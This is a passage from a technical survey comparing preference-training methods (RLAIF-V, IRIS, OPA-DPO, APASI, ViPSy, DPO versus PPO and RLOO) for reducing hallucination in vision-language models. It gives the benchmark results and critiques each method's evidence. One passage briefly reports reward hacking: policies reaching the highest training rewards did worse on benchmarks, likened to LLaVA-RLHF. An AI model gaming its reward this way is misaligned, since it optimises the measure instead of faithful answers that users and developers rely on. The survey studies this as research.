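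| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 58.4% | 20.6% |

When labellers scored whole answers, the largest one did worst, and training on its preferences made LLaVA 1.5 hallucinate more. When they scored single claims, larger labellers gave better results. People agreed with 96.7% of the 34B model's preferences when it judged claims and 66.7% when it judged whole answers. The table also shows that self-labelling works with a weak model, but not nearly as well as using a strong labeller.

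He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations*, repeated the comparison with the same 34B labeller and 8,000 pairs. LLaVA 1.5's hallucination rate was 25.5% with whole-answer ranking and 9.7% with claim-by-claim ranking. This supports splitting answers into claims, although whole-answer ranking was also clearly useful here. The check is not fully independent, because RLAIF-V's lead author also worked on this study.

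To test the sampling step, Yu and colleagues replaced the preferred answers with human-corrected ones from RLHF-V. The response-level hallucination rate rose from 10.1% to 25.7%, close to the 28.5% they got with RLHF-V's original pairs. They suspect that the human-corrected text introduced superficial patterns that DPO learned instead. But the swap also introduced text that the model would rarely write, because RLHF-V's dataset contains no answers from LLaVA 1.5. OPA-DPO builds on this second explanation, and the experiment cannot separate it from the first.

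Another result slightly favours the explanation based on style. Pairs that OmniLMM wrote and labelled also reduced hallucination in LLaVA 1.5 and three other models or model sizes, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM itself. It may therefore matter more that the two answers in a pair resemble each other than that they come from the model being trained.

The repeated rounds also helped. In a test with OmniLMM, DPO on a fixed set of pairs soon stopped improving the model, while DPO on pairs built from fresh answers kept reducing hallucination. But each round requires new sampling and labelling. According to an estimate by He and colleagues, RLAIF-V's 22,000 pairs took as much processing as 88,000 pairs would.

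### Errors that both answers share

In the dog example, both descriptions mention a clock that isn't there. The labeller caught the error both times, but this lowered both scores by one point and so didn't affect which description was preferred. DPO raises the probability of the sentence about the clock in A and lowers it in B. These effects largely cancel, so the model doesn't learn from this pair to stop mentioning the clock.

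The problem is greatest for the errors a model makes most consistently. If it mentions the clock in 90% of its answers, two independent samples differ on this point in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. At 99%, they differ in only about 2%. When they do differ, the answer without the clock is preferred only if it contains fewer errors overall. Yang and colleagues, who developed OPA-DPO, consider this RLAIF-V's main weakness and the reason it needs so much data and several rounds.

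He and colleagues try to solve the problem by building answers from separately chosen claims. In their method, topic-level preference rewriting (TPR), they group the claims from several descriptions by topic. They then ask the model new questions about each topic, such as what is on the wall, and the labeller scores all the resulting claims. The model combines the best claims into a preferred answer and the worst into a rejected one. A pair can differ on the clock even if every original description mentioned it, provided the model sometimes gets the detail right when asked directly.

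With 8,000 pairs, TPR reduced LLaVA 1.5's hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 5.9%, compared with 9.7% for claim-by-claim ranking. Without the new questions, the rate was 12.6%, so recombining claims from existing descriptions was no better than ranking those descriptions. On MMHal-Bench, even the full version with 20,000 pairs did not beat RLAIF-V.

### Ranking answers with the implicit reward

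A model trained with DPO can also score answers with its implicit reward. Yu and colleagues use this score for best-of-n selection, so the trained model ranks its own answers. Scale AI, which created M-HalDetect, had to train a separate classifier for the same purpose.

The ordinary implicit reward adds up the log ratios of all tokens, which can favour short answers. If most tokens have slightly negative values, every additional token lowers the total. RLAIF-V therefore divides by the number of tokens T:

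score(y) = (β / T) · log [ π_θ(y | m, x) / π_ref(y | m, x) ]

For example, a 40-token answer might have a total log ratio of −2 and a 100-token answer a total of −4. The short answer has the higher total, but the long answer has the higher corrected score because its average per token is −0.04, compared with −0.05 for the short one.

Yu and colleagues sampled 32 answers for LLaVA 1.5 and 16 for OmniLMM. On MHumanEval, selecting among them reduced the hallucination rate from 44.5% to 39.7% for LLaVA 1.5 (a difference of seven answers) and from 35.6% to 29.5% for OmniLMM (nine answers). Gains on MMHal-Bench were similar, but OmniLMM's response-level rate on Object HalBench stayed at 4.5%. The improvement is probably real, since nearly all the results improved, but it is modest for a method that generates 16 to 32 times as much text.

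### IRIS: choosing training pairs with implicit rewards

*IRIS* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the implicit reward to choose training pairs, so it needs no labeller. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) had already applied the idea to text-only models. Li, Yan and colleagues argue that external labels are too coarse. In RLAIF-V, for instance, two answers with one rejected claim each get the same score, however different they are, whereas log-probabilities can still distinguish between them.

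For every prompt, the model writes five answers. IRIS then calculates two implicit rewards for each, using the average log ratio per token between the current model and its previous version. The value r_image includes the image, and r_text leaves it out. The final score is

score = r_image − 0.7 · max(0, r_text − r_image)

The penalty applies if the latest training has favoured an answer more strongly without the image than with it. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the answer relies on language habits. Suppose an answer that mentions a cat has r_image = 0.05 and r_text = 0.09, while an answer without the cat has r_image = 0.04 and r_text = 0.01. The first answer scores 0.05 − 0.7 × (0.09 − 0.05) = 0.022. The second receives no penalty and scores 0.04, so it ranks higher despite its lower r_image. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the five answers form the preference pair.

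The loss combines ordinary DPO with an image pair and an anchor, as in mDPO. After two rounds, LLaVA-1.5-7B's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench had fallen from 54.7% to 8.7%, and its rate on AMBER from 40.4% to 11.3%. Coverage rose from 50.1% to 51.1%, so the model was not just mentioning fewer objects. The rate on MMHal-Bench fell less, from 59% to 50%. A third round lowered the model's score on LLaVA-Bench from 56.4 to 53.2, below the original model's 55.7.

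Choosing pairs this way is also fast. Li and colleagues needed 0.26 hours per 1,000 prompts, compared with a reported three hours for RLAIF-V on different hardware. Their lead in accuracy is less certain because they list RLAIF-V at 16.0% on Object HalBench, whereas the RLAIF-V paper reports 10.5%.

IRIS uses some human feedback, so the claim that it uses no external feedback during preference training needs qualifying. Before the first round, Li and colleagues fine-tune the model on 5,700 human-corrected answers from RLHF-V. The first round's scores compare this model with the original one, so they measure how much fine-tuning on the human corrections made each answer more likely. Human-corrected answers also replace the model's preferred answers in pairs that fail a length check or conflict with the human version.

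The implicit reward's contribution is also unclear. With DPO and the anchor but no image pair, the hallucination rate on AMBER was 25.4%, almost the same as the 25.5% listed for the model before preference training. Adding the image pair, which is not specific to IRIS, lowered the rate to 11.3%.

Li and colleagues also tried choosing pairs with r_text alone, which doesn't use the picture. The rate on AMBER was 15.6%, compared with 14.5% for r_image alone and 11.3% for the combined score. Another table in the paper gives 12.8% for a setting equivalent to r_image alone, so some of these differences may be noise. The paper doesn't report a run with randomly chosen pairs, which would have shown how much the selection matters. The evidence for using the model's own answers is stronger, as the rate was 19.0% when RLHF-V's human-made pairs were used instead.

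### How well implicit rewards generalise

"Without a reward model" describes these methods only loosely. RLAIF-V's labeller does much the same job as a reward model, as does HSA-DPO's detector, although Yu and colleagues did not train the labeller for that purpose. Razin, Lin and colleagues classify a model that scores answers by the probability it assigns to "yes" as a kind of explicit reward model (*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, 2025). IRIS has no separate judge, but it uses the policy as a reward model. "Without a separately trained reward model" would be accurate for both RLAIF-V and IRIS.

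Experiments on text-only models suggest that a separately trained reward model often judges unfamiliar answers better than the implicit reward model learned through DPO. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both on the same preferences. The two were about equally accurate on new examples from the same dataset. On other datasets, the separate reward model won more than 90% of the comparisons, with an average lead of three percentage points and a maximum of seven.

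Lin and colleagues also used each scorer to label new pairs for further rounds of DPO, much as IRIS does. Over two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 on a test of general instructions rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the trained reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how the scores are calculated. A trained reward model computes its score from the network's internal state after the whole answer, and two answers with the same meaning tend to produce similar states. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular words. Training that raises the reward for "a dog lies on a rug" may therefore leave the reward for "there is a rug with a dog on it" unchanged, or even lower it.

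In one experiment, both kinds of scorer were trained to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree. Both were always right on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the trained reward models were still always right, but the implicit rewards were right in only about 2% of cases because they had learned the original wording too closely.

The gap was smaller in a more realistic test with general chat data, and in one case it was reversed:

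| Test data | Trained reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and programming | 62.1% | 72.0% |

An implicit reward can also identify correct answers that the model cannot write. Razin and colleagues trained a small model to distinguish routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start from routes that do not. Its implicit reward was accurate 99.3% of the time, although the model never produced a correct route. This makes it plausible that a vision-language model can identify its more faithful answers even when it often writes unfaithful ones.

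None of these experiments involved images. In RLAIF-V's best-of-n selection, the trained model generates the candidates itself, so their wording should be familiar and the weakness with paraphrases should matter less. Yu and colleagues report that the same implicit reward also helped select more trustworthy answers from other vision-language models.

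## OPA-DPO: training on answers the model could have given

RLAIF-V did much worse when human-corrected answers replaced the model's own, and its experiments could not show why. Yang and colleagues, who presented OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO) at the CVPR conference in 2025, think the problem is that the model would almost never write the corrected answers itself. They call an answer on-policy if the reference model assigns it a probability above some small threshold, and off-policy otherwise. In their view, a model trained with DPO can learn to give on-policy answers but hardly learns to give off-policy ones.

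### Where preference pairs come from

Yang and colleagues divide earlier methods by how they build their pairs, and object to each:

| Method of building pairs | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Examples | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injecting errors | A reference answer | The same answer with errors added | POVID, HALVA | The errors are not the model's own |
| Correcting errors | A corrected version | The model's own answer | RLHF-V, HA-DPO, HSA-DPO | The model would rarely write the corrections |
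| Sampling | The model's better answer | The model's worse answer | RLAIF-V | Both answers may share an error |

*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (2024) introduced POVID, which adds errors to good answers and also distorts images to bring out errors the model itself tends to make. The objection therefore applies to only part of the method. On LLaVA-Bench, POVID scored 60.1 for detailed descriptions, compared with 43.3 for a model trained on human preferences.

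HALVA swaps single phrases in a correct answer. For example, it might change "a brown dog on a rug" to "a brown cat on a rug". Nam and Jeong (2026) explain in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* that HALVA's loss makes the wrong phrase less likely relative to the right one. A KL penalty on individual tokens preserves the model's general abilities.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OViP*, also argue that edited answers do not reflect a model's actual errors, and Yang and colleagues' comparison seems to support this. LLaVA-1.5-7B had a hallucination rate of 34.7% on AMBER before preference training, 34.3% after training with POVID and 32.2% with HALVA. But two later papers reported rates of 28.6% and 28.7% for POVID, so injected errors may help more than Yang and colleagues' comparison suggests.

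### Why corrected answers might be hard to learn

The argument against corrected answers goes as follows:

1. The objective that DPO shares with RLHF penalises KL divergence from the reference model. If the reference model's probability for an answer approaches zero, the penalty for giving that answer any fixed probability grows without limit.
2. A person or GPT-4V writes the corrections, and the model being trained would almost never have written them.
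3. DPO therefore cannot teach the model to give the corrected answers.

The first premise holds only in the limit. A language model's softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so the penalty is always finite and a high enough reward can outweigh it. With β = 0.1, the value used for OPA-DPO, a lead of 4 points in reward multiplies an answer's odds by e⁴⁰. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer with that lead wins 98% of comparisons, and that much agreement is not unusual when an error is obvious.

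A tiny total probability also doesn't show that an answer is unlike what the model would write. If the model gives each of an answer's 100 tokens a probability of 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁶, yet the model could easily have written it. The relevant test is whether particular tokens in the correction are much less likely than the ones they replace.

A corrected answer is often one the model could have given. Suppose the model is describing a brown dog and gives "white" a probability of 0.6 and "brown" 0.05. Correcting "white" to "brown" makes the answer 12 times less likely, if the rest of the text keeps its probability. With DPO's β set to 0.1, a reward difference of 0.1 × log 12, or about 0.25, in favour of the corrected answer would make the two equally likely.

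Other corrections add things the model missed. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5-13B describes a man playing a video game in a living room but overlooks a Christmas tree, and GPT-4V adds a sentence about the decorations. The model may give several words in that sentence a very low probability.

Yang and colleagues have a better argument for such cases, based on the weight that DPO gives each pair. The implicit reward measures relative change, so a word's reward can rise a lot while the word remains unlikely. Suppose a correction contains six words with a probability of 0.0001 each, and training raises each to 0.01. The answer's log-probability rises by 6 × log 100 = 27.6, and with β = 0.1 its implicit reward rises by 2.8. If the rejected answer's reward stays at zero, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.06. The pair then has little further effect on training, although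 the model would still choose each of the six words only 1% of the time.

They add that the problem affects only DPO, because PPO samples its training answers from the policy. But PPO optimises the same objective and would hardly ever sample the corrected answer.

### Measurements on 200 corrected answers

To test the argument, Yang and colleagues calculated the average token log-probability for each of 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. DPO alone barely changed the distribution of these averages, but fine-tuning on corrected answers before DPO clearly raised them.

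They also measured how far each stage of training moved the 7B model, using the average KL divergence per token on the same answers. DPO alone moved it by 0.039. Fine-tuning moved it by 0.276, about seven times as far, and DPO after fine-tuning moved it by 0.025 from the fine-tuned model.

This confirms that DPO hardly taught the model to give the corrected answers, but not that the KL penalty was the reason. If DPO had little effect because those answers were unlikely, one might expect it to change the model more once fine-tuning had made them likely, but it changed the model less. A simpler explanation for the small changes is the learning rate, which was 20 times lower in OPA-DPO's preference training than in its fine-tuning. DPO can also reduce its loss by making the rejected answer less likely, without making the preferred one more likely.

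### Fine-tuning on corrections before DPO

OPA-DPO first makes the corrected answers more likely through ordinary fine-tuning. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers prompts about 4,800 images.
2. GPT-4V sees each image, the model's answer and a reference answer. It rates every sentence from 1 to 4, classifies the errors and rewrites wrong sentences with as few changes as possible.
3. The model learns to imitate both the corrected and the reference answers.
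4. DPO starts from this fine-tuned model, which also serves as the reference model. Both the corrected and the reference answers are preferred to the original one.

The DPO stage also uses image pairs and anchors, as mDPO does, and gives sentences different weights. The weights are meant to focus training on errors, but in the paper as printed, completely accurate sentences get the highest weight (2.5) and completely wrong ones the lowest (1.0).

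Rafailov and colleagues had already recommended fine-tuning text models on preferred answers before DPO. OPA-DPO's reference answers were the preferred answers in RLAIF-V's dataset, so OPA-DPO benefits from RLAIF-V's selection as well as from GPT-4V's corrections.

Yang and colleagues report these results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Training | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench, response level | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
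|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% | 61% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% | 52% |
| DPO alone | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% | 45% |
| RLAIF-V | 16.2% | 50.4% | 16.0% | 38% |

DPO alone reduced the hallucination rate on AMBER by about a third, so off-policy corrections do help. But after fine-tuning, DPO halved the rate. The difference was larger for the 13B model, where DPO reduced the rate by 14% on its own (from 31.8% to 27.5%) and by 40% after fine-tuning (from 21.4% to 12.8%). This is the paper's best evidence for fine-tuning first, regardless of why it helps.

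Fine-tuning alone raised coverage slightly, so DPO caused the drop from 51.6% to 47.9%. But coverage was almost the same after DPO with or without fine-tuning, so the 7B model did not get from 22.6% to 11.6% by mentioning fewer objects.

OPA-DPO's lead over RLAIF-V is less clear. It had 46 fewer hallucinated descriptions out of 1,004 on AMBER and nine fewer out of 300 on Object HalBench, but seven more hallucinated answers out of 96 on MMHal-Bench. RLAIF-V also kept more coverage. (The paper's abstract gives reductions of 13.26% on AMBER and 5.39% on Object HalBench relative to the previous best method. The table implies 28% and 19% relative to RLAIF-V.)

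OPA-DPO needs less data, with 4,800 samples compared with 16,000 for the version of RLAIF-V in the table. Even with 2,400 samples, its hallucination rate on AMBER was 15.1%, compared with 26.8% for DPO alone.

HSA-DPO fits the pattern less well. Yang and colleagues count it among the methods with off-policy corrections, but LLaVA-1.5-13B trained with it had a hallucination rate of 13.4% on AMBER, close to OPA-DPO's 12.8%. A likely reason is that LLaVA-1.5-13B rewrote the answers for HSA-DPO, so the corrections probably used wording it was already likely to generate.

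### Choosing error-free answers with a classifier

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, tested the on-policy idea more directly. They also tried to prove that off-policy training leaves a model's dominant hallucination in place. Their theorem is that, for a single word choice, training on one correct word never narrows the gap between the most likely wrong word and any other correct word.

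The proof contains a sign error, and correcting it shows that the gap shrinks. Suppose the dog is brown, and the model gives "white" a probability of 0.5, "brown" 0.3 and "tan" 0.2. If the training text has "tan", one large update changes these to about 0.31, 0.23 and 0.46. "White" stays ahead of "brown", as the theorem's weaker conclusion requires, but its lead falls from 0.20 to 0.08, and "tan" has overtaken both. The theorem also leaves out DPO's push against the rejected answer, so it gives little reason to think off-policy DPO must fail.

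Yu and colleagues trained a classifier, based on the 7B model Qwen2-VL, to judge whether an answer contains any hallucination. They trained it on 8,400 answers labelled by the text-only model DeepSeek-V3, and its input includes a reference answer as well as the image. For each prompt, the model being trained generates five answers. Each training pair consists of a preferred answer that the classifier judged free of hallucinations and a rejected one that it judged to contain some. If all five answers pass or all five fail, the researchers drop the prompt.

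This addresses RLAIF-V's problem with shared errors, because with a perfect classifier, an answer containing a hallucination would never become the preferred one. However, the model learns nothing from prompts it always gets wrong.

LLaVA-1.5-7B first went through a round of DPO with reference answers as the preferred ones. The researchers then compared several versions of a second round, all with the ordinary DPO loss:

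| Second round | Object HalBench, response level | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 50% |
| Model's own answers preferred | 13.7% | 34% |
| Reference answers preferred | 24.3% | 48% |
| Model's own answers, without dropping any prompts | 19.0% | 65% |

Replacing only the preferred answers added 32 hallucinated descriptions out of 300 and 13 hallucinated answers out of 96. This is a cleaner test than OPA-DPO's, because the images and the rejected answers stay the same. But the reference answers are less likely under the model and also differ in style from the rejected ones, and, as with RLAIF-V, either could be the cause.

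The last row shows that on-policy data alone is not enough. Keeping every prompt nearly doubled the data, but the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was higher after the second round than before it.

The full method, which gives extra weight to pairs the model was unsure about, reached 30% on MMHal-Bench, compared with 45% for OPA-DPO and 38% for RLAIF-V. Some of this lead may come from the labels. DeepSeek-V3 graded the classifier's training answers as MMHal-Bench's judge does, using a list of objects and a reference answer to score each from 0 to 6, so the classifier may have learned that judge's standards. In the same comparison, the method had a slightly higher hallucination rate than OPA-DPO on AMBER (13.6% versus 11.4%) but also higher coverage (48.6% versus 45.5%).

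### APASI: errors that the model injects itself

If injected errors help little because they are not the model's own, one option is to have the model write the errors itself. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes APASI (autonomous preference alignment via self-injection), which does this without a judge or human labels.

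APASI uses the model's own description as the preferred answer. It creates the rejected answer by replacing about a fifth of the sentences with invented ones, choosing later sentences more often because hallucinations tend to occur there. To invent a sentence, it picks an object that the model often mentions together with those in the description, such as a chair when the description includes a couch. The model then completes a phrase like "There is a chair" without seeing the image, so the sentence comes from language patterns it has learned. The preferred description may contain errors too, but the rejected one should contain more.

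Changing how the errors are made had a large effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench:

| Version | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.0% |
| APASI | 38.1% |
| Random objects instead of typical ones | 44.4% |
| Only the object's name replaced | 49.6% |
| No object suggested | 66.7% |
| Reference answers as the preferred ones | 38.1% |

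Random objects gave about half the improvement that typical ones did, and swapping single words gave almost none. Lu and colleagues suggest that a swapped word often fits its context so badly that the model learns little from rejecting it. This supports the objection to training a model on injected errors it would not make itself. When nothing prompted the model to invent an object, the new sentences were not reliably wrong, and training on them made hallucination worse.

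The reference answers in the last row worked just as well as the model's own. This is consistent with the on-policy argument, because they came from the data used to fine-tune LLaVA, so the model had already learned to write text like them. Yang and colleagues count such answers as on-policy for the same reason.

Expanding the dataset from 23,000 to 130,000 images reduced the rate to 23.2%, close to the 20.8% listed for RLAIF-V. APASI therefore needs many more images to get a similar result, though no one has to check the answers.

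### ViPSy: the same hints given to different models

ViPSy (vision-driven preference synthesis), by Nam and Jeong, gives the model hints about the image when it writes its training answers. The model first writes eight captions, and an image generator turns each into a picture. A judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares these pictures with the original image and lists the objects they share. The idea is that real objects should recur across pictures made from different captions, while an object invented in one caption should not appear in the original.

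With this list as a hint, the model writes eight new descriptions, and the judge picks the best and the worst. DPO trains on 7,000 such pairs without the hints, so the model has to learn to write the better description from the image alone.

Nam and Jeong also kept the hints but had stronger models write the descriptions. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's results after training on each set:

| Author of both descriptions | AMBER hallucination rate | Object HalBench, response level |
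|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.8% | 51.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 18.5% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.3% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 25.6% | 29.6% |

LLaVA was the best source of its own training data, even though it was much weaker than the other models. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since LLaVA's result on AMBER had a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points over five runs. When the stronger models wrote only the initial captions, the hallucination rate stayed between 12.0% and 12.4%, so the choice of model to write the answers in the pairs matters most.

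This experiment also helps answer the question that the RLAIF-V and classifier experiments left open. The same model wrote both descriptions in each pair, so DPO could not separate them by differences in style between authors. Training on the stronger models' data still gave much worse results, which suggests that the fit between the answers and the trained model matters too. RLAIF-V's results with pairs written by OmniLMM had suggested otherwise.

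But the test changes both the preferred and the rejected answers. The stronger models use words that LLaVA would rarely choose, and they probably also make fewer and different errors. DPO on their answers might fail because LLaVA cannot learn the preferred ones, because the rejected ones don't contain its usual mistakes, or because the two are too similar in quality. OPA-DPO tries to solve only the first of these problems.

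The hints also show that training answers don't have to be exactly what the model would have written. LLaVA might have left out some of the hinted objects if it had seen only the image, so the hints probably make its answers somewhat less on-policy but more accurate. Without the hints, the hallucination rate on AMBER was 19.7%, about twice as high as with them.

In Nam and Jeong's comparison, OPA-DPO had a hallucination rate of 13.7% on AMBER, compared with 9.6% for ViPSy. They do not report coverage, so part of ViPSy's lead could come from mentioning fewer objects. ViPSy also helped newer models less, lowering the rate from 24.6% to 17.3% for InternVL3.5-8B and only from 26.4% to 23.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

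## Direct and reward-model training compared

Most recent systems for reducing hallucination use DPO, but this does not show that DPO works better than training with a reward model. Nearly every system also has its own base model, images and labels. A fair comparison would keep all three the same. Amirloo and colleagues came closest in 2024, when they trained one model, LLaVA 1.6-7B, with several methods.

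Unlike DPO, PPO uses both a trained reward model and fresh answers from the policy. Online DPO uses fresh answers but no trained reward model, so including it helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of the fresh answers.

### DPO with fixed and fresh answers

The Apple comparison starts from POVID's 17,000 preference pairs, in which GPT-4V had inserted errors into good answers. Ordinary DPO used these pairs unchanged. Online DPO used the same loss but kept only the images and prompts. The policy wrote new answers during training, and the larger LLaVA 1.6-34B ranked them. Mixed DPO chose at random between a POVID pair and a newly generated one.

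| Training | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 68.13% |
| DPO | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 73.48% |
| Online DPO | 86.49 | 2.94 | 82.61 | 68.45% |
| Mixed DPO | 88.03 | 3.10 | 82.75 | 74.53% |

MMHal-Bench-V is the team's version of MMHal-Bench, in which the judge sees the image.

Amirloo and colleagues conclude that fixed pairs improve faithfulness more, fresh answers improve helpfulness more, and mixing the two gives both benefits. They suggest that POVID's pairs were built to differ in hallucination, whereas two fresh answers may contain many of the same errors, as in RLAIF-V.

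Most of these differences are small compared with the noise. If the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over MMHal-Bench's 96 questions has a margin of error of about 0.4, which is more than any gain in the table. Another table in the paper gives the untrained model's LLaVA-Bench score as 78.96 instead of 80.85, a difference as large as online DPO's gain. The rise in coverage is more convincing. With POVID's pairs, the share of objects in the picture that LLaVA mentioned rose by five to six percentage points, so its improvement on POPE did not come from saying less.

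Newly generated answers had a clearer advantage with RLHF-V's images and prompts. Ordinary DPO on the human corrections raised the MMHal-Bench-V score to 3.26 but cut the LLaVA-Bench score to 70.58. Online DPO reached 3.27 on MMHal-Bench-V and kept the LLaVA-Bench score at 79.66 and coverage at 68.13%, compared with 64.26% coverage for ordinary DPO. This similar gain came with little loss of helpfulness, which fits the argument for on-policy data.

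However, the results of online DPO depend on the judge. When LLaVA 1.6-7B ranked its own answers to POVID's prompts for training, it scored 2.72 on MMHal-Bench-V, no better than without training.

### PPO and RLOO

Amirloo and colleagues also tried two reinforcement learning methods that need a reward model. One was PPO. The other was REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples k answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with those of the others:

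advantage of answer i = r_i − average reward of the other k − 1 answers

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The team used k = 4 answers per prompt. If their rewards are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the best answer has an advantage of 3 − 1 = 2, and each of the others has an advantage of 1 − 5/3 ≈ −0.67. RLOO uses the average reward of the other answers as its baseline, which replaces PPO's value network, so it needs three networks instead of four.

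The reward models were versions of LLaVA 1.6-7B trained on different preference data. One dataset was VLFeedback, which also supplied mDPO's pairs. It has 80,000 prompts from nine datasets, with answers from 12 models that GPT-4V graded. About 37% of the answers came from GPT-4V itself and 35% from LLaVA 1.5 models.

The table shows how often each reward model picked the better answer in pairs held out of training. The last two rows are for models that the team simply asked to judge, without training them on preferences:

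| Judge | POVID | RLHF-V | VLFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on POVID | 99% | 34% | 59% |
| Reward model trained on POVID and RLHF-V | 97% | 68% | 63% |
| Reward model trained on VLFeedback | 76% | 53% | 82% |
| LLaVA 1.6-7B, untrained | 93% | 82% | 79% |
| LLaVA 1.6-34B, untrained | 99% | 94% | 91% |

The untrained 7B model did far better on RLHF-V's pairs than the reward model trained on VLFeedback, although both share the same base model. The reward model's errors therefore can't all come from failing to recognise what is in the images. Training on general preferences seems to have taught it to score something other than faithfulness, or at least to give it too little weight.

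With the POVID reward model, both PPO and RLOO were unstable and the policy's answers collapsed. With the VLFeedback reward model, training was stable. The policy in these runs answered POVID's prompts. The results below include DPO on each dataset for comparison:

| Method | Preferences | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 68.13% |
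| DPO | POVID | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 73.48% |
| DPO | VLFeedback | 81.84 | 2.99 | 90.75 | 66.67% |
| PPO | VLFeedback | 87.54 | 3.09 | 80.17 | 67.19% |
| RLOO | VLFeedback | 87.17 | 2.72 | 78.72 | 64.57% |

Amirloo and colleagues compare PPO with DPO on POVID and conclude that reinforcement learning did not reliably beat DPO, the simpler method. The two tied on MMHal-Bench-V. The DPO-trained model did slightly better on POPE and mentioned more objects, while the PPO-trained model kept more of its original helpfulness.

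But that comparison changes both the preference data and the algorithm. The results differ when DPO is trained on VLFeedback, the same preferences used to train PPO's reward model. DPO gained ten points on LLaVA-Bench but lost nearly five on POPE, whereas PPO improved slightly on POPE and barely changed on LLaVA-Bench. One could read this as evidence that PPO is better for faithfulness and DPO for helpfulness.

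The prompts also confound this comparison, because PPO used POVID's images and questions while DPO used VLFeedback's. The team noticed that the models trained with reinforcement learning changed in much the same way as the model trained with DPO on POVID, even though their rewards came from VLFeedback. The choice of images and questions may therefore explain part of the difference. The comparison lacks an experiment with the same preferences and prompts for both methods, which would settle the question.

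The team also found that the policies with the highest training rewards did not do better on the benchmarks. A stronger KL penalty gave lower rewards but better benchmark scores. This is a milder form of the reward hacking seen in LLaVA-RLHF.

### The effect of the data

The choice of preference pairs mattered more than the choice of algorithm. To compare datasets fairly, Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.6-7B with ordinary DPO on 5,000 pairs from each:

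| Pairs | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 71.80% |
| VLFeedback | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 68.03% |
| RLHF-V | 84.39 | 3.35 | 72.09 | 64.68% |
| VLFeedback with inserted errors | 85.59 | 3.33 | 86.65 | 68.66% |

RLHF-V's corrections gave the best MMHal-Bench-V score and the worst POPE score, so even the ranking of datasets for faithfulness depends on the test. The datasets differed by up to 15 points on LLaVA-Bench, while the three versions of DPO on POVID differed by about four.

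For the last row, the team kept VLFeedback's preferred answers and had GPT-4 create the rejected ones by inserting plausible errors into copies of them. This probably helped because the two answers in each pair then differed mainly in those errors rather than in style. The trained policy did worse when a weaker model inserted more obvious errors.

Taking the preferred answers from a stronger model brought no benefit. With preferred answers from GPT-4V, the trained model scored 3.02 on MMHal-Bench-V and 86.77 on LLaVA-Bench. With answers from LLaVA 1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one being trained, it scored 3.01 and 88.64. GPT-4V had ranked these LLaVA answers above the alternatives, so the experiment does not show that any answer from a weak model would work as well.

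The team then tried to produce the rejected answers without GPT-4. Its method, bias-driven hallucination sampling (BDHS), cuts each sentence of a good answer at a random point and has the model complete it while attending to only about 1% of the image vectors. Given "A brown dog lies on", the model might write "a couch" because the rug is hidden. A separate program compares the result with the original and reruns the completion if the two mean nearly the same thing.

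On 5,000 of POVID's images and prompts, BDHS raised coverage to 75.58% and the LLaVA-Bench score to 86.33, but the MMHal-Bench-V score stayed at 2.71. That score rose to 2.99 when the model generated new rejected answers throughout training. Both runs used the same preferred answers, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the new rejected answers, but the gain of 0.28 is within the noise for a 96-question benchmark. Neither version needed a reward model or an outside judge.

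VLFeedback also shows that a large general dataset can do little for faithfulness. Training Qwen-VL-Chat with DPO on the full dataset, which produced Silkie, lowered its hallucination rate on AMBER from 31.0% to 29.0%, according to figures that Yang and colleagues collected for OPA-DPO. Plain DPO on HSA-DPO's pairs, which target hallucination, lowered the same model's rate to 19.7% with far less data.

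### The retest of LLaVA-RLHF

Yang and colleagues also retested LLaVA-RLHF, the best-known system trained with PPO, and the results look bad for reward models:

| Model | AMBER hallucination rate | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, response level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 34.7% | 61% | 55.7% |
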